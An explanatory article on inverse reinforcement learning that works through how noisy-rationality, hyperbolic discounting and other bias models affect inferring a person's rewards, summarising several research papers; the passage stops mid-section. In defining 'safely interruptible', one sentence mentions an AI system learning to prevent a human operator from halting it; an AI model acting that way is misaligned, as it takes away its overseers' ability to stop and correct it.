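# Interruptible, ignorant and inconsistent agents: learning preferences from imperfect behaviour

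## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a machine, wants by watching what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a rule that gives points for outcomes and searches for behaviour that earns many points. IRL tries to infer such a rule from the agent's behaviour. This is difficult because people are often bad at getting what they want. They stop planning too soon, act on false beliefs and give in to temptations they had meant to resist, so a researcher who assumes that their actions show what they want will sometimes be wrong.

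Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it a formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, intended both for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system is maximising. Economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s, which they called structural estimation. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use nearly the same mathematics for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily that there is little historical evidence of what a tax cut would do. Economists could still simulate a cut by inferring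 Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the old tax.

AI researchers want to learn preferences because they are hard to write down, even for a task as simple as scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which Google researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, note that Russell and others have proposed it for a more ambitious purpose, teaching human values to AI systems, eventually including ones far more powerful than any human.

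A machine built to serve someone needs to infer that person's goal correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine built to imitate someone can use a wrong inferred goal, provided it helps the imitation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The hypothesis that this person simply likes smoking predicts very well that they will smoke tomorrow, but it may still be wrong about what they value.

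### A walk to lunch

Suppose Nadia leaves her office for lunch. A noodle shop is two blocks to the left of the door, and a vegetarian café is four blocks to the right. The *states* are the situations she can be in: at the door, at each corner, or inside each restaurant. The *actions* are what she can do there, such as walk left, walk right or go in. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given her current state and action. Walking right normally takes her one block to the right, but if roadworks blocked the pavement one day in ten, it would leave her where she was with probability 0.1.

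A *reward function* represents what Nadia wants by giving a number to each state or action. (Some papers, including the one by Evans and colleagues, call it a "utility function".) Suppose a café meal is worth 6 points to her, a noodle lunch 4, and each block of walking −0.5. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards, together with a starting point and a rule for discounting later rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

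A *policy* is a rule saying what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. Nadia's might be "turn right at the door, keep going, enter the café". A *planner* is the procedure that turns her reward function into her policy. Ignoring delay for now, a perfect planner would compare 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 points for the café with 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 for the noodles, and send her right. With the same reward function, a planner that considered only the nearest restaurant would send her left.

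An observer sees the policy, or samples of it, but not the reward function or the planner. To infer the reward from the policy, the observer has to assume something about the planner. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model. If it leaves out how the agent really decides, the model is *misspecified*. Suppose Nadia uses the nearest-restaurant planner and turns left, but the observer assumes she plans perfectly. The café is worth 2 points more to her than the noodles, but the observer will conclude that the gap is at most 1, since a larger gap would have justified the two extra blocks.

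One reason to learn the reward function rather than just the policy is that it still applies when circumstances change. In slides for their paper, Evans and colleagues describe the reward function as an enduring cause and the policy as its contingent effect. If Nadia's office moves, "turn right at the door" becomes useless to her, but her taste in lunch stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even earlier work that models human error, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that the person's policy is fixed over time. This assumption fails for someone who is still finding out which restaurant she likes.

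### Acting on beliefs

So far Nadia has known everything relevant. In practice she may not know whether the café is open, and from her door an open café and a closed one can look the same. Researchers call this situation *partial observability*, and the corresponding model a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent in such a model holds a belief, a probability p(s) for each possible state s of the world, and acts on that. When it makes an observation o, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

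p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We calculate the right-hand side for every state, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Nadia thinks the café is open with probability 0.9, and that finding it closed would mean no lunch. The café trip is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 on average, still better than 3 for the noodles, so she turns right. Now a colleague mentions that the café's windows looked dark. If the windows look dark on 10 per cent of the days when it is open and 80 per cent of the days when it is closed, the chance that it is open with dark windows is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that it is closed with dark windows is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Her belief that it is open therefore falls to 0.09/0.17, or about 0.53. The café trip is now worth about 1.2, so she goes left, even though her tastes have not changed.

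An observer who ignores a person's beliefs can badly misjudge what that person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. On the assumption that the person knew it was closed, IRL would infer that they wanted something else, such as to go for a walk.

### From actions back to rewards

Real people do not repeat the best action every time, so a usable planner has to allow for variation. The usual choice is the *softmax* rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

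P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

Here EU(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The number α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. The agent chooses at random when α = 0 and approaches perfect choice as α goes to infinity. With two options, the probabilities depend only on α and the difference in expected reward. The café beats the noodles by 1 point, so Nadia turns right with probability 0.5 at α = 0, about 0.73 at α = 1 and about 0.88 at α = 2. The rule treats all error as random, which is convenient but contestable as a description of people.

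Economists derive the same formula, which they call multinomial logit, from a different assumption. In their version, as Rawat and Rust explain, Nadia never makes a mistake. Each day she has reasons for and against each restaurant that the researcher cannot see, such as a craving or a friend at the noodle shop. If those reasons follow a particular probability distribution, her choices look exactly like softmax choices to the researcher, so the formula covers her as well as someone who makes mistakes.

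Bayes' rule now turns the planner around:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave reward function R before seeing the actions. P(actions | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with that reward function would have acted this way, and the planner supplies it. The result, P(R | actions), is the *posterior*.

Suppose an observer has two hypotheses about Nadia and gives each a prior probability of one half. On the first, she has the reward function above, and the café trip is 1 point better. On the second, she likes both meals equally, at 6 points each, and the noodle trip is 1 point better because it is shorter. With α = 2, a right turn has probability 0.88 on the first hypothesis and 0.12 on the second. One right turn raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.88, and a second the next day raises it to 0.98. If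 she goes left on the third day, it drops back to 0.88. If the observer had assumed α = 0, none of these turns would have changed the probabilities. The observer's assumptions about how Nadia plans therefore determine how strongly each action counts as evidence, as well as which hypothesis it supports.

With two hypotheses, the calculation can be done by hand. With realistic reward functions, the observer has to solve the agent's whole planning problem again for each candidate, and Steinhardt and Evans note that most IRL work therefore approximates. In cognitive science, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe propose that people use the same inversion to understand one another, assuming roughly rational planning and reasoning backwards from actions to goals and beliefs.

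### Why even a perfect agent's reward is not unique

Even if Nadia plans perfectly, knows everything and never makes mistakes, and the observer knows this, her behaviour still fits many reward functions. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate its causes, some of which are harmless.

Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change a perfect agent's behaviour; as Amin and Singh put it, the agent should not care whether its reward comes in dollars or cents. Adding the same constant c to the reward in every state doesn't change behaviour either, because the agent receives it whatever it does. Amin and Singh prove this with matrices, but a short sum also shows it. In their setting, time runs on for ever and each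 step's reward counts for γ times the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Every policy therefore collects the same extra amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies stays the same. This result depends on time never ending. If the counting stopped at the restaurant door, an extra point per block would favour the longer walk.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what a perfect agent does, but it can change what an imperfect agent does. Under softmax, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α, so an observer who doesn't know α can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences but often makes mistakes, or has weaker preferences and follows them more reliably.

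A constant reward function, which describes an agent that does not care what happens, fits any observed behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell showed that the reward functions consistent with an observed optimal policy are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, each requiring that a particular departure from the policy not increase the agent's expected reward. The all-zero reward function always satisfies them, so further observation can never rule it out. Ng and Russell therefore proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it provides no evidence about what the agent wants.

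A subtler way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state an arbitrary number. Each step's reward then adds the number of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. Along any endless route these changes cancel, except for the starting state's number, which is the same whatever the agent does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that such changes always preserve the optimal policies, and characterises every transformation that does so. A reward function can therefore look very different from Nadia's and still lead her to the same café.

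The remaining ambiguity comes from having watched too little. If a perfect Nadia always turns right, the café might be worth 2 points more than the noodles or 20 points more. An experimenter could narrow this down by moving the café further away, one block at a time. If she gives up on it once it is more than six blocks away, the gap is 2 points, on the scale where each block walked subtracts half a point. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition function can recover a perfect agent's reward function, up to units and a constant, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. The exception is an agent whose reward function is constant. How much the leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward is used. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm if the reward is used only in the environment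 where it was learned, but that using it in a new environment is not guaranteed to be safe.

All of this assumes that we know the agent's planner, meaning how it decides what to do. If we don't, it is also ambiguous whether its behaviour reflects what it wants or how it decides, and this ambiguity is harder to resolve.

### Rewards that come later

Most IRL work assumes *exponential discounting*, in which a reward t steps away is worth γ^t times its face value. An exponential discounter may be very impatient, but their preferences are always consistent over time. If they can have 100 dollars on one day or 110 dollars the day after, they make the same choice whether the first day is today or a month away, because either way they are comparing 100 with 110γ.

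Many behavioural studies, which Skalse and Abate cite, suggest that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. It weights a reward at delay d by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures how steeply value falls with delay. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with the two payments. Take k = 1 and count in days. Today, 100 dollars counts in full and 110 dollars tomorrow counts as 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the 100. Put the same pair 30 days away and the values are 100/31, about 3.2, and 110/32, about 3.4. Now the person prefers to wait for the 110. Nobody has learned anything new, yet by the thirtieth day the preference has flipped. With these numbers it flips nine days before the first payment, where both options are worth exactly 10.

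### Interruptible, ignorant and inconsistent agents

Nadia turns left, even though by her own numbers she should turn right. This could happen in several ways without any change in what she wants from lunch.

Her planning may have stopped early. Perhaps she thought of the noodle shop first and found it good enough, and the lift doors opened before she considered the café. Here, an *interruptible agent* is one that can stop planning early and act on a partial plan. Evans and his colleagues call planners with such limits "bounded". Their companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, covers planners that estimate a plan's value from random simulations and planners that are greedy or short-sighted (summarised in Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). The term "safely interruptible" has a different meaning and describes an AI system that a human operator can halt without the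 system learning to prevent this.

An *ignorant agent* acts on false or incomplete beliefs about the world. If Nadia wrongly thinks the café closes on Tuesdays, going left on a Tuesday is the right choice given what she believes.

Or she may have changed her mind on the way out. An *inconsistent agent* is one whose ranking of the same options changes with time, so it abandons its own plans. Suppose Nadia discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, where one unit of delay is the time it takes to walk a block. Twenty units before leaving, she values the café trip at 0.15 and the noodle trip at 0.13, so she plans to go to the café. At the door the values are 0.16 and 0.58, because the noodles are now close and the café is still some way off. An inconsistent agent is *naive* if it fails to foresee its own changes of mind and *sophisticated* if it foresees them correctly, in which case it may plan around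 them.

In each of these cases, an observer who assumes that Nadia is a perfect, well-informed and consistent planner will conclude from her left turn that she does not like the café enough to walk there.

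## Treating mistakes as random noise

The simplest way to explain Nadia's left turn is to call it a slip. On this view, people mostly do what suits them best, and their mistakes are random, with serious ones less likely than minor ones. This is noisy rationality, the softmax rule introduced above, and most IRL research assumes it. The assumption is better than it looks, but it fails badly for people who keep making the same mistake.

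### Why researchers assume noise

If Nadia turns right on Monday and left on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, an observer who allows for no mistakes has to give a probability of zero to both the hypothesis that she prefers the café trip and the hypothesis that she prefers the noodle trip. A perfect planner who preferred the café trip would never have turned left, and one who preferred the noodle trip would never have turned right. The only remaining hypothesis is that she is exactly indifferent, which is unlikely. Softmax allows for mistakes, so in the earlier example, with α = 2, a left turn after two right turns only lowered the probability that she prefers the café trip from 0.98 to 0.88.

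Softmax also requires the observer to specify only one number, α, and no theory of temptation, forgetfulness or haste. In the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) defend it as a simple and tractable model that psychologists have tested on real human choices. They add that its choice probabilities vary smoothly with the agent's utilities, which makes some inference techniques possible. For example, a computer can adjust a candidate reward function slightly, check whether the observed actions have become slightly more probable, and repeat. If the model assumed a perfect planner, most small adjustments would have no effect until one abruptly changed the predicted action.

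In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a closely related model in *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. Many patterns of behaviour are compatible with a limited set of demonstrations, and they proposed choosing the most random pattern that still matches the demonstrations on average. That way the observer assumes no regularity that the data do not support. In the version now in common use, the agent behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of

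Σ γ^t × (R(s_t, a_t) + λH(π(s_t)))

Here H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is in each state, and λ sets the weight given to entropy. The best policy under this objective again has a softmax form. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) say that noisy rationality has had great success in a variety of applications. They note that practitioners prefer the maximum-entropy approach because it scales better to large problems than Bayesian IRL, which keeps a full posterior over reward functions.

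*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the approach easier still by reducing maximum-entropy IRL to two standard machine-learning tasks. A classifier estimates how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Regression then estimates a long-run value for each action, and the reward follows from those values. Since many reward functions would fit the agent's behaviour equally well, the researcher has to choose a reference point, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing.

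If the aim is only to predict behaviour, the method's predictions worsen gradually as its assumptions get further from the truth. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the gap between fitted and real behaviour that depends on how far the assumed family of models lies from the truth, plus terms that shrink as demonstrations accumulate. Softmax also predicts people's behaviour fairly well, though it is not always the best model. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found that models of limited thinking time matched or outperformed softmax at predicting navigation routes, human utterances and chess moves.

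Softmax also has a good defence as a way to find out what people want, which is harder than predicting what they do. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which false assumptions about the planner are harmless. Their observer has unlimited data, assumes a particular planner, and finds a reward function that would lead that planner to exactly the agent's policy. A false assumption is harmless if this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. Assuming perfect planning is never harmless when it is false. Assuming softmax is harmless for many other kinds of planner, because the agent only has to take every action with some positive probability and take the best action in each state more often than any worse one.

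A later summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random. Such an agent makes terrible mistakes as often as mild ones, which contradicts the softmax formula. An observer who assumes softmax will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies.

Getting α wrong does even less harm. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. This assumes that α is the same everywhere. If Nadia is alert at noon and groggy at seven, the observer will still identify her best actions, but may misjudge how much more she cares about one thing than another.

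### Nine mornings out of ten

Suppose Nadia's alarm goes off at half past six, and on nine mornings out of ten she presses snooze. The softmax rule gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

P(snooze) / P(get up) = exp(α × (U(snooze) − U(get up)))

The observed ratio of sleeping in to getting up is 9. If the observer sets α = 1, they infer that sleeping in has a utility ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than getting up. With α = 2, the difference would be about 1.1. For any positive α, the observer infers that sleeping in is the better option.

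This may be correct. Perhaps Nadia enjoys the extra sleep and doesn't mind rushing, and got up on the tenth morning by accident. But suppose she resolves every evening to get up and is annoyed with herself every day by nine o'clock. Then her mistakes were on the other nine mornings. Softmax can't represent this possibility, because with two options it always treats the less frequent choice as the mistake. Skalse and Abate's guarantee doesn't cover this case either, because it requires the best action to be the most frequent one.

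More data would only make the observer much more certain of an estimate with the wrong sign. After ten mornings, the estimate is 2.2, with a standard error of about 1.1. After a thousand mornings with 900 snoozes, the estimate is still 2.2, but the standard error is about 0.1.

A good fit does not show that the assumption is true either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the simplest way to fit any softmax model is to set each action's reward to the logarithm of that action's probability. For Nadia, that gives −0.11 for snoozing and −2.30 for getting up, and the difference is again 2.2. This method fits any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever produced the behaviour. The paper warns that if the agent does not choose according to a softmax model, the inferred reward may not be the agent's own.

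Evans, Stuhlmüller and their co-authors distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random error may be a good description of someone throwing a ball or trying to locate a distant sound, but not of someone who always plans to finish assignments early and always finishes them just before the deadline, because that person's mistakes are easy to predict. Evans and his co-authors also observe that big mistakes in one part of life do not imply highly random behaviour in the others. An observer who explained Nadia's mornings by giving her a very low α would have to expect her to choose her lunch, clothes and route to work almost at random too.

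### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans built a small model of procrastination in which one can follow this kind of error day by day. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works and loses 1 point, or waits and loses nothing. If she works, she later receives a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny penalty that grows with every day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn R. The observer knows how many points she loses by working and the size of the delay penalty, and tries to infer R. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

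They compared two models of Alice. In the "Optimal" model, she plans correctly apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. In the "Possibly Discounting" model, she is either that kind of planner or a hyperbolic discounter whose degree of discounting is unknown. In both models, the observer uses Bayes' rule to estimate R and the other unknowns together.

After Alice has waited six days, an observer using the Optimal model is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that finishing the task is not worth the work to her. A consistent planner who cared about the task would have done it on the first day, since delay only adds to the penalty, so each further day of waiting looks like more evidence that she doesn't care.

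When Alice does the task on the ninth day, the estimate of R returns to roughly its starting value, rather than rising well above it, even though she has just put in the effort. Without noise, a planner in this model works immediately or never, so no value of R can explain eight days of waiting followed by work. The model can explain the sequence only if Alice's choices are very noisy, and very noisy choices carry little information about R. In the extreme case where she tosses a coin each day, this exact sequence has a 1 in 512 chance whatever R is, so the observer learns nothing about R from seeing it.

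An observer using the Possibly Discounting model never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care, because hyperbolic discounting can explain why someone who cares would wait. Suppose that k = 1, that finishing is worth 2.5 points to her, and that the reward arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny penalty, she values working today at −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she decides to wait. The same calculation leads her to put it off each day until the ninth, when she can no longer wait. She works then because 0.25 is better than nothing.

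Alice is a constructed example, and Steinhardt and Evans gave the second observer exactly the bias that explains her behaviour. A different kind of procrastinator might have fooled both observers. The example is still useful because it shows that the Optimal model is most misleading in the middle of the nine days, when an assistant deciding whether to remind Alice about her paper would most need to know that she cares about it. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

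### Ninety-nine boring days

Noisy rationality could give wrong answers about people like Alice and still predict their behaviour well, so researchers might not notice that it needs replacing. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal and how the tasks lead to it could be right every time, but small errors about the details could easily bring it below 99 per cent. A researcher who chose the model with more correct predictions would then pick the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

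Scoring the models by the probabilities they assign leaves the correct model a little more room for error than simple counting does. Suppose the boring-task model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the boring task every day, including the last. Its total log score is 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.6. A model with the right goal scores higher if it assigns a probability above about 0.946 each day to what the person actually does. That is still a demanding standard for a model of somebody's long-term plans.

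Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone who studies to pass an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys studying, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. They call this reasonable, but they point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated text essentially as a linear sequence. Tree structure mattered mainly in unusual sentences, so modelling it correctly hardly improved the average score. A person's goals may likewise matter mainly on unusual days. If a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, the person would take it, but the boring-task model would predict that they would continue the boring task.

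### When the wrong model is worse than none

Alice has only one bias and one unknown reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered many more biases by starting from the Bellman update, a standard calculation that a perfect planner can use to work out how good each state is:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

For each action a in state s, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, then averages the results, weighted by probability. It keeps the highest average as the new value of s. It repeats this for all states until the values converge. Chan and colleagues created biased planners by altering one part of this calculation at a time.

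| Part of the update | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the maximum | Boltzmann noise | Usually, but not always, picks the better action |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats outcomes as more predictable than they are |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Immediate reward | Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily |
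| Adding present and future reward | Extremal | Aims for the best single moment instead of the best total |
| Discounting | Myopia or hyperbolic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. In each environment, three states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a known bias and a known reward function then acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer calculated the exact posterior over the 64 candidates. They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true candidate, so lower is better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score ln 64, about 4.16.

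When the simulated person was biased and the observer assumed softmax noise, the observer did far worse than one who knew the bias. In some cases it did worse than if it had kept its prior, because a wrong model can shift probability away from the truth. If the true candidate starts at a probability of 1 in 64 and the observer lowers it to 1 in 1,000, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.9.

Chan and colleagues show how this happens on a small grid with two rewards. A short-sighted person walks to the nearer reward because the other lies beyond the few steps they consider. An observer who assumes softmax noise thinks the person weighed both, and so infers that the nearer reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one, even though the distant one may be much larger.

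In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax noise. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. An observer who mistook one of these kinds of short-sightedness for the other still did significantly better than one who assumed softmax noise. For a researcher deciding what to model, it therefore seems more important to find out what kind of mistake people make than to measure its size precisely.

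### Why a biased person can be easier to read

Chan and colleagues found that every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which a biased person, if modelled correctly, revealed more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person did. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism gave the best results.

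An observer can learn about people's rewards from their behaviour only if people with different rewards behave differently, and rational people often don't. On the small grid, a rational person takes the long way round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it otherwise, so the observer can learn its value by watching this person but not the rational one.

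Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 (ln 4) from guessing evenly. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The observer's log loss for these drivers was 0.690, about ln 2, which is what an observer would score after narrowing four equally likely candidates to two.

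Random noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect planner who prefers the café by 1 point behaves exactly like one who prefers it by 3 points. A softmax agent with α = 1 goes to the café 73 per cent of the time if it prefers it by 1 point and 95 per cent if it prefers it by 3, so the rate of mistakes reveals the strength of the preference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some simple two-action problems, softmax behaviour identifies the reward completely while perfect behaviour reveals nothing about it. This helps only if the agent's mistakes actually follow the softmax distribution.

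The experiments used only simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, experimenters cannot choose a real person's biases or look up their true reward function to check the answer. The results therefore show how much harm a wrong model would do if people had these biases, one at a time and in small artificial environments, but not how far real people's behaviour is from softmax. It is also easier to do harm by ignoring someone's biases than to benefit from them, since Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting requires a precise model of the person's irrationality.

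### How much a small error costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse predictor of the other. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and measure its error by the squared distance between the inferred and true values of θ.

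The pessimistic answer is a theorem about problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, the person's real behaviour could be as close as you like to that model and still produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In one example, people with a particular extreme reward function are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour barely changes, but the observed action becomes overwhelming evidence for that reward function, which the observer doesn't suspect. Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived and unlikely to arise in practice, which seems fair.

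Their optimistic answer is that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity described in the previous section. The other is strong log-concavity, and the constant c measures its strength. Roughly, it means that once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, further increases never make it more attractive. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch back to vanilla. Many plausible kinds of behaviour meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

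The paper also derives bounds for particular biases, but these can be very loose. Suppose a person has five possible actions and rewards no larger than 1, and uses a discount factor of 0.9 while the observer assumes 0.99. The formula for short-sightedness then allows a KL divergence of up to 900, which is more than two such policies could differ by. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, and the case for using the approach in practice rests on experiments.

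In those experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, people who were short-sighted, and people who misjudged the power of a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander or were still learning to fly it. Small errors in the model of the person consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy on these recordings to imitate the players, and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce models of increasing accuracy. As the models became more accurate, the observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily.

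This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The imitation policy was also used in place of the real players, so the most accurate model was correct by construction, and the others approached it in a straight line. Researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour have no such line to follow, and may make it better in one respect and worse in another.

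Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically very close but rank policies in opposite orders, if all their rewards are tiny and have opposite signs. They can also be far apart but rank every policy the same way, if one is a large multiple of the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

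By this measure, small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that under softmax and a wide range of other models, very different reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. With α = 1, Nadia turns right 50.25 per cent of the time if she prefers the café by 0.01 points, and 49.75 per cent of the time if she prefers the noodles by 0.01 points. A tiny error in the model could make an observer confuse the two, and the inferred reward function would then be as wrong as possible by Skalse and Abate's measure. This hardly matters for Nadia, who barely cares which restaurant she goes to, but the measure deliberately ignores how strong preferences are overall.

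Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss. If the observer assumes a discount factor or transition function that is even slightly wrong, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions can reach 0.5. Potential shaping, described in the previous section, helps to explain why. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the number assigned to each state, and this leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent discounts by the same γ. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the true one is 0.98. Shaping that has no effect on behaviour at 0.99 adds an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) to each step at 0.98. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, entering that state appears to be worth an extra 10 points, which would outweigh all of Nadia's preferences about lunch.

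An observer would have to consider some very strange reward functions to make this mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that the problem may disappear if the observer considers only a restricted set of reward functions that includes the true one. In Lunar Lander, the observer only has to find the landing pad, so hidden shaping isn't possible, which may be partly why Hong and colleagues' results look so good. Writing a short list of reward functions that is sure to include one capturing everything a person values is much harder.

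None of these results helps with Nadia's alarm clock. Suppose she prefers getting up to snoozing by 2.2 points but presses snooze on nine mornings out of ten. The softmax model predicts that she would press it on only one morning in ten, so the KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is about 1.76. If the observer considers preferences of up to 2.2 points in either direction, Hong and colleagues' conditions hold with c = 0.09, and their bound allows an error of up to about 6.3 points. The observer infers a 2.2-point preference for snoozing, so the actual error is 4.4 points, the largest possible in that range.

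## Writing temptation and false beliefs into the model

An observer who treats all mistakes as random will conclude that Nadia prefers snoozing to getting up, because she snoozes on nine mornings out of ten. Evans and colleagues allow for systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Their observer assumes that an agent may give in to temptation or act on a false belief, and infers from the agent's actions what it wants and whether it has either fault. Evans had already developed models of both faults in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*.

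False beliefs alone can't explain why a smoker like Fred keeps smoking. Fred is an example from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the online textbook that grew out of this work. He knows the health risks, knows from experience what cravings are like, and keeps trying to quit. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule changes them only when it observes something. Fred has observed nothing new, so the model can't explain his smoking by saying that he briefly comes to believe, several times a day, that it is a good idea. His craving changes what he wants at that moment without giving him any new information about the world. To represent him, the model needs an agent whose ranking of the same options changes with time.

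### From softmax to temptation

The starting point is the softmax agent from the earlier sections. The expected utility of each of its actions has two parts, the reward the agent gets now and the expected utility of what it does next:

EU(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

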